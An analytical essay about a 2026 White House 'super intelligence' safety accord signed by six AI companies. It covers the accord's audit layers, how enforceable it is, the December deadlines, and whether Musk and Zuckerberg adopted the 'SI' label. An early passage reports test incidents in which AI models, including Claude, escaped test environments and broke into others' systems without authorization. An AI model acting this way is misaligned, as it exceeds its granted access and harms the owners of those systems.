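Unlike the order, which only tells federal agencies what to write, the accord covers what companies do. Its six signers agreed to set up safety checks on their most capable models and to let outsiders test whether the checks work. Trump posted the accord on Truth Social as a page of text and a page of signatures, so some reports describe it as one page long and others as two.

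The accord applies much the same arrangement to AI models that listed companies apply to their finances. Such a company has routines to prevent errors and theft, internal auditors who check that staff follow the routines, an outside firm that audits the accounts, and a board committee that hears from all of them.

### Four layers of checks

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the fullest account of the accord's text. The most basic commitment is to internal controls. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should monitor their capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue what their developers intend) during training and after release. The controls have to cover risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The company should also ensure that its models don't hack into technical systems or gain access to them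 in other unintended ways.

Events can test the commitment about hacking because it concerns a result, while nearly everything else in the accord concerns procedure. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other people's systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar testing incidents. Half the signers had therefore already had the kind of failure they were promising to prevent. If the commitment is taken literally, one more break-in would breach the accord, however careful the company had been. The signers probably meant something milder, such as taking serious precautions, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether they had done that.

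The next commitment is an internal team that checks that the controls work as intended and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. Outsiders can usually find out whether a company has such a team, but not whether anyone listens to it. If OpenAI executives did dismiss internal warnings before the break-ins, as the New York Times reported, the weak point was management, since people at the company had seen the danger.

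An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls work. The words "or evaluator" seem to allow a small research group that tests models for dangerous abilities as well as a large accounting firm. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that the signers also committed to routine stress tests. A financial auditor checks a company's books against detailed public rules and gives an opinion that investors can read. There are no comparable agreed rules yet for the safety of frontier models, and the accord's auditor reports to the company's own board. Mascellino's account includes no duty to tell the public anything.

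An independent committee of directors carries out the board's part. It oversees the people running the controls, hears from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find. This layer might have helped at OpenAI, because a committee can overrule an executive who ignores a warning. Its value depends on how independent the directors are. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace any director, so committee members who tried to stop a release against his wishes would risk losing their seats.

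The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These meetings could be important because they might produce the rules that the auditors lack. Three months before the accord, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argued in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) that providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards by which others measure their AI systems. The accord fits this description rather well, since the companies write the standards, choose the auditor and receive the report.

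Finally, the signers accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but committed to them whether or not that happens. They set no dates in September, so a company that had done nothing could always say it had not started yet.

### No promise about the name

Pearl says that Trump later treated the signatures as an agreement to use the new name, but he quotes no wording from the accord to support this, and Mascellino's account of the contents mentions no such agreement. Mascellino notes that the accord uses Trump's new term, then turns directly to the order about the name. Mascellino would probably have mentioned a promise by six companies to adopt the name at that point if the accord had contained one. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, explain only that "super intelligence" in the document refers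 broadly to AI.

The accord almost certainly doesn't require its signers to use the SI label. Signing a document with the term in its title doesn't commit them to using it, though Trump may have expected them to, and an executive who had just signed might have found it awkward to object.

### Trump's answer to the reporter

Asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding." The exchange takes five seconds in Roll Call's transcript. The next question was partly inaudible. The one after that was about what a bad actor could do with the technology, and Trump answered by talking about what good actors were doing in medicine. Nobody had asked him by then what "morally binding" meant or what would happen to a company that broke its word.

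Trump's answer was fairly modest, since he said "I think" and claimed no legal force for the document. He was less modest when, as Basu reports, he compared the accord to "a constitution". No court will strike down laws or give orders to officials under the accord, as courts do under the Constitution.

Trump did mention a legal backstop, saying, according to Stanciuc, that "we automatically have regulation" from the Department of Justice and the FBI. This is true of people who use AI to commit crimes, but it's doubtful for the incidents that preceded the accord. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. If an AI agent breaks into a system that none of its developers wanted it to enter, a prosecutor may find nobody with the required intent. A reporter raised this problem at the start of the session, and Trump replied by correcting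 the name.

### What could make the promises enforceable

Congress could impose the same duties by statute, which would apply to companies whether or not they agreed and could carry a penalty. One possible model is the frontier AI law that Newsom signed in California on 29 September 2025, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework. As signed, it lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow that framework. The accord has no comparable means of enforcement, and Mascellino says it creates no new regulatory requirements.

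A contract binds only those who agree to it, but a court will enforce it. American law generally requires that each side give something in exchange and that both mean to be legally bound. The accord looks weak on both counts. Trump can't bargain away Congress's power to legislate, and the accord leaves room for future laws, which weakens any argument that he gave the companies freedom from regulation in return for their promises. The accord is also voluntary, which suggests that nobody meant it to be enforceable in court. The government could get a contract by other means. The Pentagon, for example, could write the four layers into its next purchase of a language model, and the seller would then owe them to the Pentagon.

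Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company for deceptive practices, which include statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. This applies even to statements the company didn't have to make. Facebook, as Meta was then called, had no general federal duty to let its users keep their information private, but it told them they could. The commission charged it with deceiving them, and the company settled in 2012 by accepting an order about its future conduct. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order.

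The accord was less directly addressed to consumers than Facebook's privacy settings were. Its signers made their promises beside the president, and many of their customers have probably never read them. A promise about the future also isn't deceptive merely because the company later breaks it. The commission would have a much stronger case if a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had. Investors could also sue over such a false statement if it mattered to the share price. State attorneys general could enforce their own states' laws against deception without federal permission.

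At present the accord depends mostly on reputation. A company that breaks it can lose the trust of customers, staff, investors and the president, though it may care about that a great deal or hardly at all. A company that makes false claims about its compliance also faces some legal risk under deception law.

### Whether signing creates a moral duty

There is a reasonable argument that the accord binds its signers even without a court, though "morally binding" could be just a polite way of saying "not binding". The executives made a promise by signing in public, and promises create duties. These duties are specific enough that people would notice a breach, and a company that committed one would face some consequence.

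The clause about future laws suggests that the signers made a promise. "Should" can express advice as well as commitment, so a company might say it had only endorsed a description of good practice. But that is hard to maintain if the signers committed to the measures whether or not anyone codifies them.

It also matters who received the promise, because that person can normally release whoever made it. If the six companies made their promise to Trump, he could release them and nobody else would have grounds for complaint. But Zuckerberg's remarks suggest that the promise was also made to the public. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that at the White House he described the layers of auditing and controls and stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. A company that offers its promise as a reason for the public to trust it has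 made that promise to the public, and the president can't waive it on their behalf.

Few people deny that promises create duties between individuals, but Newsweek's commentary, as summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), disputes that this applies to the accord. It argues that AI can't conceive of morality, and that morality is perhaps the last word one associates with American boardrooms. The point about AI is irrelevant because the accord puts duties on the companies and none on their models. The point about boardrooms is better, but it supports a narrower conclusion. If executives tend to ignore their moral duties, that is a reason not to rely on those duties, but it doesn't show that the executives have none.

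A promise to a dying friend binds even if nobody else heard it and nothing bad will happen to the person who breaks it. In the same way, the accord could create a duty even if a breach would go unnoticed and have no consequences for the company. But detection and consequences matter a lot for whether the duty changes what a company does, which is what most people want to know.

Some of the accord's commitments are easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone could eventually discover that a company had no outside auditor, but hardly anyone outside the company could discover that its monitoring had stopped working, or that the board committee had read the auditor's report and done nothing. The commitments that would prevent a break-in require people to do their jobs, which is harder to check than whether the company has appointed them.

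The critics' strongest argument is that companies lose little by breaking the pact. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) makes this complaint in its headline and describes a pact that leaves the companies to police themselves. A company that breaks its promise does lose some reputation, but it loses least when several companies fail together, because none of them then looks worse than its rivals. The threat of bad press is also weakest when keeping the promise would hurt a company most, since a company that could lose months to a competitor by delaying a model may prefer the bad press.

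The signatures shift the burden of explanation onto the signers. In August 2026 a company without an outside auditor could say that it had considered the idea and found it unnecessary. After 29 September a signer without one has to explain why it said it would have one and doesn't. The signatures add less to the internal controls, because a company whose model might help somebody make a chemical weapon ought to be watching for that whether or not it signed.

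### Cooperation instead of regulation

The administration doesn't accept that the lack of penalties is a defect. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, on the day of the signing, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump made a similar point, saying "we can't stifle it".

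This approach has considerable advantages. The companies know far more than any regulator about how their models behave, and they are more likely to share what they know with an official who can't fine them for it. Statutes are slow to pass and hard to correct, while the techniques for testing models change every few months. In September, six competitors agreed to outside audits, and in December, 65 days later, they agreed to dates for hiring the auditors, a pace Congress rarely matches.

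But cooperation is hardest when the two sides want different things. If a company finds a serious flaw a week before a launch and wants to launch anyway, an official who has only goodwill to rely on can do little to stop it. The argument from speed also supports voluntary promises mainly as a beginning. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* argues that "soft law", meaning standards that nobody can enforce, was never meant to be permanent, and that treating it as permanent could produce a decade of voluntary commitments with no enforceable accountability. The signers left open the possibility of legislation, so they don't seem to have regarded the accord as a full replacement for it either.

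### The commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced similar voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, and Apple followed in 2024. All but xAI of the six signers of the 2026 accord had thus already made safety promises to a president.

The eight commitments of 2023 were broader than those of 2026. The companies agreed, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses before release, to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. They also agreed to report publicly on what their systems could and couldn't do, a duty that doesn't appear in Mascellino's account of the accord. But the 2023 commitments included nothing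 like the accord's requirement for a board committee.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on whether their public disclosures showed they had kept their promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

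These scores probably understate what the companies did. A company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose how would score zero, and there are decent security reasons not to disclose it. But people who rely on a public promise can't count compliance they can't see, and the 2023 commitments gave outsiders no way to get the missing information. The accord's outside auditors could improve on this if they publish their findings. If only the board sees them, a future study would have the same problem.

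The companies had intended the 2023 promises to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Biden moved toward such regulation in October 2023 with an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Twenty months later he presented another set of voluntary promises, partly to the same companies. This is roughly the pattern the Federation of American Scientists warns about.

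### The December deadlines

The accord had one advantage over many such documents because someone in government followed it up. In early October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent among the task force's members. The group formally adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

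On Thursday 3 December, officials from the task force met the six signers and agreed on dates, which the White House published on X that evening. SpaceX had replaced xAI on the list, having bought it earlier in the year. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the five commitments. The right-hand column of the table below adds what someone outside the company could check.

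| Date | What each company agreed to do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Names and job titles, if the company releases them |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's identity, if either side releases it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement itself |
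| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards, if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its commitments | Very little, since boards meet in private |

Only the roadmap has to be public by its nature. The last commitment is also softer than the others, because a company that aims to meet in January but meets in April has arguably kept its word.

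The auditors should be in place by the end of December, but the minimum standards for the controls aren't due until a month later, so an auditor who started promptly might have nothing to audit against. The companies may want the auditor's advice while they write the standards. That would be sensible, but an auditor who helped write a rule is not ideally placed to judge whether it is strict enough. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring one on 30 December, even if nobody examined a model until the summer.

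Even so, the dates make the accord more useful, because they make it easier to tell when a signer has broken it. From 1 January 2027, "not yet" is no longer a sufficient answer from signers who haven't done what they promised.

### If a signer misses 31 December

If one of the six companies had no external auditor by New Year's Day, the task force would presumably know, since it could ask. The public might not know for some time, because the company agreed to hire an auditor but not necessarily to announce one. Reporters would ask all six, though, and refusing to answer would look bad if the other five had named theirs.

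The companies are less likely to miss the deadline openly than to meet it only superficially. They had four weeks, with Christmas in the middle, and a company could sign a short engagement with a consultancy and call it an external auditor. Whether this kept the promise would depend on what the consultancy was allowed to see. It could assess whether the controls work if it had access to the models, the monitoring logs and the staff, but not if it only read policy documents. In that case, the company would have met the deadline without fulfilling the purpose of the commitment.

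A company that openly admitted it had no auditor would face no legal penalty. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the pact carries no penalty for missing the date. No statute requires the auditor, the government probably has no contract to sue on, and failing to hire someone isn't a crime that the FBI can investigate. The Federal Trade Commission would also have a weak case, since a company that admits it is late isn't misleading anyone about its present state. The commission's case would be stronger if the company had told customers in January that an auditor was at work. Companies therefore face more legal risk for lying about missing the deadline than for missing it, which gives them a reason to be frank or say nothing. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the commission in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the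 December meeting, so at least one person there would recognise a deceptive claim.

The White House has other means of pressure. Clayton could call the chief executive, and Trump could post about the company by name, which most executives would rather avoid. The government also buys AI and decides which advanced chips Nvidia may sell to China. But the administration might well prefer to quietly extend the deadline. The accord is Trump's evidence that companies can police themselves, and announcing that one of them had failed at the first deadline would help the people who want a statute.

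A company that missed the 31 December deadline would still have a moral duty to hire an auditor, and would also owe an explanation. If it hired a serious auditor on 8 January and explained the delay, it would have broken its word by a week, but few people would hold that against it. If it still had no auditor in June and had stopped mentioning the subject, critics could fairly accuse it of abandoning the promise, but the accord would give them no other recourse.

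## What Musk and Zuckerberg said on their calls

Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to analysts on the same afternoon, 21 October. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press report stamped about half an hour after Tesla's call was due to begin, already covers what Zuckerberg told analysts on Meta's call, so neither man can have taken much of a cue from the other. Musk said "SI", an abbreviation he seems to have picked up about three weeks earlier, and his companies wrote it into their financial reports. Zuckerberg used a phrase he had already used on the corresponding call a year before. News reports wrongly treated the two men as doing the same thing.

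### What would count as switching

Switching words means giving up the old one and using the new one in its place. A chief executive who has switched from "AI" to "SI" talks about "our SI investments" instead of "our AI investments". He may still say "AI" now and then, but "SI" has become his normal word for the technology. Most readers would take a headline about switching to mean this kind of replacement.

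A speaker can also use both "SI" and "AI". If he never said "SI" before, that is a real change, but he hasn't stopped saying "AI". He might be gradually replacing "AI" with "SI", or he might say "SI" only when the president could be listening. Telling which requires comparing several occasions with different audiences.

A speaker may also keep using a similar word of his own. That is easy to mistake for a change here, because "super intelligence" and "superintelligence" sound identical. On a call, only the abbreviation "SI" is distinctive. Otherwise, whoever types up the transcript chooses the spelling. A reporter with Trump's order in mind could hear Zuckerberg's usual term and think he was following the order.

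What a speaker applies the word to is a better guide to whether he has adopted Trump's usage than how often he says it. Trump's "SI" covers existing technology, even spam filters, whereas Zuckerberg's 2025 letter used "superintelligence" for something Meta hoped to build. If Zuckerberg said the word twice as often but still meant what Meta hoped to build, he would only be talking more about the future. He would have switched only if he used it for things he used to call AI, such as the software that picks which ads people see.

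An executive's answers to analysts are better evidence of his habits of speech than his company's filings, which are worded deliberately, because in answering he mostly says what he is used to saying.

### The word counts

Meta's official transcript of its 29 July call (Meta, 2026) shows how its executives talked two months before the order. No full transcript was available for Tesla's July call, SpaceX's call or the October calls at Tesla and Meta, so the October rows in the table include only words that news reports attribute to each man.

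| Speaker and call | "AI" | "superintelligence" | "SI" | "super intelligence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, Meta, July 2026 | 20 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Susan Li, Meta, July 2026 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zuckerberg, Meta, October 2026 | no transcript | at least 1 | no transcript | no transcript |
| Musk, Tesla, October 2026 | at least 1 | no transcript | at least 1 | no transcript |

Zuckerberg's July total includes names he could hardly avoid. Five of his twenty uses of "AI" were in "Meta AI", the company's assistant, and three of his nine uses of "superintelligence" were in "Meta Superintelligence Labs". Excluding these names, he said "AI" fifteen times and "superintelligence" six times, including four uses of "personal superintelligence".

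Li, Meta's finance chief, said "AI" seventeen times, mostly about advertising tools and the cost of computing. She said "personal superintelligence" only once, near the end of her prepared remarks. At Meta, the phrase seems to be used mainly by Zuckerberg and in closing remarks.

In July, Zuckerberg also used the two words for different things. He used "AI" for what Meta already had, including its advertising tools, recommendation systems and spending, and "superintelligence" for something still to come. He said Meta would need new hardware "as we get closer to personal superintelligence", and told an analyst that such a system would have to understand everything going on in a person's life. He also called Meta the only major company "building AI with the primary goal of putting superintelligence" into people's hands. In Trump's vocabulary, both terms would become "SI" and that sentence would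 no longer make sense.

In July, Zuckerberg said "AI" fifteen times outside the product name. If he had replaced the term by October, that count should have fallen to roughly zero, and he should have used "SI" or "superintelligence" when talking about advertising. Otherwise, an October transcript would look much like the July one.

### Musk

Lawler reported that Musk corrected himself on the day of the lunch. This suggests that he still said "AI" out of habit but wanted to switch to "super intelligence," at least with Trump standing nearby.

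Within two weeks, Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI arm from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), published on 12 October. He was replying to a follower on X who had asked whether he would take up Trump's suggestion.

Musk seems to have followed through on his reply on X, which alone would be poor evidence because he says many things there that come to nothing. *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia. ARD #196* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter of 30 October, describes SpaceX's AI unit as "now called Super Intelligence". By December the name had spread to Tesla, which Musk's reply hadn't mentioned. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) refers to official X accounts called SpaceX Super Intelligence and Tesla Super Intelligence. The article is about Groktimus,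 which 함 calls AI and which combines Tesla's vision technology with the Grok model to operate a computer in real time.

A unit's new name doesn't show how its staff talk, or even what they sell. Parekh reports that Anthropic accounted for about 35% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, all of it paid to the Super Intelligence unit for computing power. Much of that unit's business is therefore renting computers to a competitor.

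The financial reports are stronger evidence, because a company has to use ordinary sentences to describe its business there. Taken at face value, 문's description of SpaceX's third-quarter report means the company replaced "AI" with "SI", though it's less clear how thoroughly. Parekh's account of the same quarter confirms the unit's new name, but a report could use "SI" in every name and heading and still use "AI" in the small print about risks.

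EconoTimes' *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump's Order* (2026) reports that Tesla used "SI" in a product heading in its filing and told investors it was spending on research and development to advance "SI, software and fleet-based profits", at some cost to profitability for now. In its quarterly updates of 2024 and 2025, Tesla had told shareholders to expect growth in "AI, software and fleet-based profits". The company appears to have replaced "AI" with "SI" in a stock phrase, while its plans for making money from software presumably stayed the same.

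"SI" appeared in the reports of both the car maker and the rocket company in the same quarter, shortly after Musk had promised it for one of them. It's hard to believe that each company's staff came up with it without him. This doesn't prove that he chose the word, since a chief executive certifies a quarterly report but needn't have drafted any of it.

Musk himself was less consistent in October. On the Tesla call, he was talking about demonstrations of humanoid robots, which Tesla is developing under the name Optimus. According to 문's Korean version of the remark, Musk said they weren't yet really using any kind of advanced "AI or SI".

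When he said "AI or SI", he may have been using "SI" as another name for AI and adding the new term after the old one had slipped out, which would make the phrase a milder version of his correction at the White House. Or he may have meant two levels of ability, with "SI" as the higher one, which is roughly Bostrom's sense of the term and not Trump's. The first reading is more likely, given what he did on 29 September and what Tesla wrote in its filing. A recording might settle it, because a speaker who corrects himself usually pauses. On either reading, he said "AI" to investors three weeks after the order.

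He had made nearly the same point about robots earlier in the month. Speaking by video link to a gathering of technology fans at Tesla's factory in Austin, he said that almost all complicated robot demonstrations are choreographed in advance, with somebody working a remote control. 中国蓝新闻's *马斯克称演示机器人是预编排不是真AI* (2026), dated 12 October, reports that he added that such robots aren't real AI, because a real AI robot has to cope with situations it hasn't met before. Nine days later he repeated the argument, this time using the term "SI".

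Musk said "SI" on the earnings call, while the account of his fan event uses "AI". This at most suggests that he used different terms with the two audiences. We have the fan event only in Chinese, and a Chinese journalist might well write "AI" whichever abbreviation Musk had used, since Chinese readers know it.

Musk used the term in both remarks while playing down what robots can do. Stanciuc (2026), in *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*, reported the day after the call that Musk wanted 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots practising in an "Optimus Academy" because Tesla doesn't have enough data to train them. He could have chosen a better context if he had been trying to advertise the new name, which makes it more likely that the term was becoming part of his ordinary speech.

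"Switched" is about right for what Musk's companies put in writing, which replaced "AI" with "SI" in the name of a unit, in a heading and in at least one standing phrase. It is too strong for Musk's own speech, because reports quote only one sentence from the Tesla call, and it contains both terms. "Musk has started saying SI" would be accurate. A full transcript of the call could change this assessment. If he said "SI" far more often than "AI", he had switched, but if he mostly said "AI", he had only mentioned the new term.

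### Zuckerberg

In Meta's October results release, Zuckerberg named two launches as milestones toward "delivering personal superintelligence for everyone": Muse, an AI agent that runs errands for its user online, and Muse Wonder, which he calls Meta's first frontier model. On the call, according to Veiga, he told analysts that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts. EconoTimes reports that he also said Meta had been talking about personal superintelligence for more than a year.

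Zuckerberg was right about that, and he had used the phrase with investors as well as in his public letter. On the October 2025 call, he said he wanted to make the company the leading frontier AI lab, "building personal superintelligence for everyone" (Meta, 2025). A year later, the phrase was "delivering personal superintelligence for everyone".

The evidence that Zuckerberg said "SI" is a line in 문's article, which reports that he told analysts the goal is to deliver personalised "SI" to everyone. He never used the abbreviation in July, so this would have been new. But the abbreviation is probably 문's. The article's opening sentence introduces "SI" as the short form of the Korean word for superintelligence, and the rest of Zuckerberg's line matches the English statement in the release almost word for word. A journalist who translated "personal superintelligence" and then shortened it would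 have written this same sentence. EconoTimes, writing in English about the same two calls, attributes "SI" only to Musk.

Meta's press releases are better evidence of a switch. In the July release, Meta (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that "AI is accelerating our core business today", and his short statement there doesn't mention superintelligence. His October statement mentions personal superintelligence but not AI. A reader who compared the two and knew that the order came between them could fairly suspect that he had changed his vocabulary.

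But Zuckerberg had also changed the subject. His July statement was about advertising, recommendations and selling to businesses, which he had always described as AI. His October statement was mostly about Muse. *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that days before the lunch, at Meta's annual Connect event, he said he expected Muse to grow into "the personal superintelligence that billions of people" would use. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that he expects the agent to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do. Given those expectations, Muse was always going to lead the October statement, and he was already using the phrase "personal superintelligence" for what it was supposed to become.

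On the July call Zuckerberg said that "these AI investments are paying off". In the October release he said, "Our investments are paying off", without "AI". Meta's writers may have been avoiding a word that the president had attacked two weeks earlier, or they may have just wanted a shorter sentence. Zuckerberg didn't call them SI investments, so this isn't the replacement that the news reports described. His statement in the release is only two sentences long, so it is very little evidence of how Meta writes in general.

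Zuckerberg's keynote at Connect on 23 September was unlikely to be a response to the new name, which Trump had announced at the United Nations the day before, because companies write and rehearse such keynotes well in advance. Zuckerberg also still used both "AI" and "superintelligence", much as he had in July. According to Newsroom America, he said AI would be "much bigger and more important" than virtual reality, and that Meta was therefore building devices for personal superintelligence.

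Outsiders were mixing up the terms before Trump took an interest in them. In July Zuckerberg published an opinion piece about Meta's plans for the technology. An analyst on that month's call referred to it as his "op-ed on AI for everyone", while Ortutay (2026), *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%*, referred in its headline to his "op-eds about superintelligence". If people who follow Meta for a living used both terms for the same argument in July, it isn't surprising that some reporters in October thought one was a substitute for the other.

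Zuckerberg very likely still said "AI" on the October call, though this is harder to establish because the reports quote so little of it. "AI" had been his usual word for most of Meta's business, and avoiding it for a whole call would have taken some effort. Avoiding it would also have been striking, but neither 문 nor EconoTimes mentions it, although both were writing about exactly this change of vocabulary.

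"Switched" is therefore the wrong word for what Zuckerberg did. He was saying "personal superintelligence" to investors a year before the October call, and there is no good evidence that he has ever called Meta's existing technology "SI". Between July and October, the phrase moved from the body of his remarks to the first line of the results release, in the quarter when Meta launched a product to go with it.

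## Did the lunch cause the change of words?

The lunch probably didn't cause either man's choice of words. Musk's change most likely resulted from Trump's wider campaign for the new name, which began before the lunch and persuaded people who didn't attend the lunch. Zuckerberg had already been using his phrase for more than a year.

News reports gave a simpler account. PC Format's Polish article *Musk oraz Zuckerberg ulegają Trumpowi i wymieniają AI na SI* (2026) said that Musk and Zuckerberg do whatever Trump tells them. The next day, Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* repeated that the two men had replaced "AI" with the new term. Both articles drew on the same CNBC story of 30 October, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. PC Format also wrote that Musk had renamed SpaceX itself, although he had promised a new name only for its AI unit.

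For the lunch to have caused the change, roughly four things have to be true:

1. Musk and Zuckerberg changed the words they use.
2. They changed them after the lunch.
3. Somebody asked them to, at the lunch or later.
4. They wouldn't have done it otherwise.

The lunch could have caused the change of words even if nobody asked for it, since a guest can take a hint. But evidence of a request would make that explanation much more convincing than the timing alone does.

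### Whether they changed, and when

The claim fails for Zuckerberg because there is no good evidence that he has taken up "SI". Even PC Format says in his defence that Meta founded its Superintelligence Labs long before Trump had his idea.

Musk changed his wording quickly, at least partly. Right after the lunch, he corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" in front of reporters. On Sunday 4 October, according to Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, he posted on X that there would be no more AI and that SI was better. Later that day he agreed to rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI.

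SpaceX adopted the name SpaceXAI for the unit only on 6 July, five months after buying xAI. Musk could have chosen almost any name then, and he chose one with "AI" in it. He changed his mind within three months, and Trump's campaign is the obvious possible reason. But SpaceXSI was the unit's third name that year, so Musk probably needed less persuading than the head of a company that had kept its name for decades.

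Musk's posts came five days after the lunch, but also ten days after the state dinner for Xi and twelve days after Trump's UN speech. Trump's "enemy" post of 8 October can't have caused the renaming, because Musk had announced it four days earlier. The dates can't be used to separate the effect of the lunch from that of the order, because both happened on the same day.

### Who asked

Trump had already used his UN speech to ask everyone to say "super intelligence". After the speech, the State Department ordered American diplomats to use the term, as Scribner (2026) reports in *Trump: Anyone saying "AI" is "THE ENEMY!"*. An executive who wanted to please Trump could therefore have known to use it without attending the lunch.

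It is not known whether Trump also asked his guests in private to use the term. He later claimed that the signers had agreed to use it, but that is weak evidence of what he said at the lunch. The only request that Musk answered publicly came from a user on X.

EconoTimes concluded that the available records don't establish a connection between the order and either man's wording. That isn't surprising, because a chief executive who changed his wording to please the president would be unlikely to tell analysts. Other executives' behaviour is more informative.

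### Signers and non-signers

If the accord or the lunch changed how people talked, those who signed or attended should have switched terms, and most of the others shouldn't have.

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, took up the label more eagerly than any other signer. Lawler reports that he used it repeatedly in a panel discussion at the White House. When he said "AI", he corrected himself and added, "I am going to get good at this." He also began calling data centers "super intelligence factories".

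Huang resigned in November for unrelated reasons, so we can't know whether he would have kept using the term "super intelligence" on an earnings call. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the finance chief, Colette Kress, took the November call as interim chief executive. Her statement in Nvidia's results release of 17 November covers the company's momentum and its new Vera Rubin computing platform, but mentions neither AI nor SI. The banner on the company's news site still reads "Artificial Intelligence Computing Leadership". Kress's statement is only three sentences long, but the term seems to have been Huang's choice more than Nvidia's.

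The other signers were less enthusiastic. Sundar Pichai signed for Google but kept saying "AI" on the October call of its parent company, Alphabet, according to a CNBC report cited by EconoTimes. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, but Pearl found no public use of "Super Intelligence" by Sam Altman, who was still writing "AI" on X on 6 October. Pearl adds that Altman would have to rename his company to embrace the term fully. Musk renamed SpaceXAI, but OpenAI's name is much better known. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but had said too little by then for Pearl to classify him. The evidence on Altman and Amodei dates from 12 October, and either may have changed his position since.

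Satya Nadella, whose company Microsoft didn't sign, used both terms. On 10 October he published a blog post calling for an emergency brake on the technology. Siegler (2026), in *SIgh*, counted four uses of "Super Intelligence" in the post's roughly 500 words, including one in the title, and none of "AI". Microsoft's letter to shareholders, published under Nadella's name, used "SI" eight times, according to 문. But on the earnings call later that month, Nadella went back to "AI" and listed "Designing AI to empower people" among the company's priorities.

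Andy Jassy of Amazon said "AI" more than a dozen times in his opening remarks. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce renamed one of its products, announcing that "AIForce is officially SIForce". IBM used "Super Intelligence" in its October results release, but its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, still said "AI" on the call.

| | Took up the SI label | Kept "AI", or no known use of "SI" |
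|---|---|---|
| Company signed the accord | Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | Sundar Pichai (Google), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic, unclear) |
| Company did not sign | Marc Benioff (Salesforce), Satya Nadella (Microsoft, in writing), IBM (in its results release) | Andy Jassy (Amazon) |

Only one of the four signers in the table adopted the label, compared with three of the four non-signers. Including Musk and Zuckerberg would make it two of six signers. Signing was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an executive to change his vocabulary. Pichai evidently didn't read his signature as a promise about words, or didn't feel bound by it. Benioff had made no promise, so something else must have led him to adopt the label.

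Benioff and IBM are in the table because their use of "SI" made news. Thousands of other companies neither signed nor changed anything, and no reporter wrote about them, so we can't conclude from the table that signing made people less likely to say "SI".

The same eight differ even less when grouped by whether they attended the lunch. Huang, Pichai, Amodei and Nadella attended, and two of them took up the label. Altman and Benioff did not attend, and Jassy and Krishna were not on the guest list. Two of these four also took up the label, if IBM's use of it is counted as Krishna's.

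Eight cases are too few to show that the lunch had no effect. Even a strong pattern would have been hard to interpret, because the guests weren't a random sample of executives. People who accept an invitation from the president mostly want to get along with him, and that wish could lead them to use his favourite word even without the lunch.

### The report that three companies had dropped "AI"

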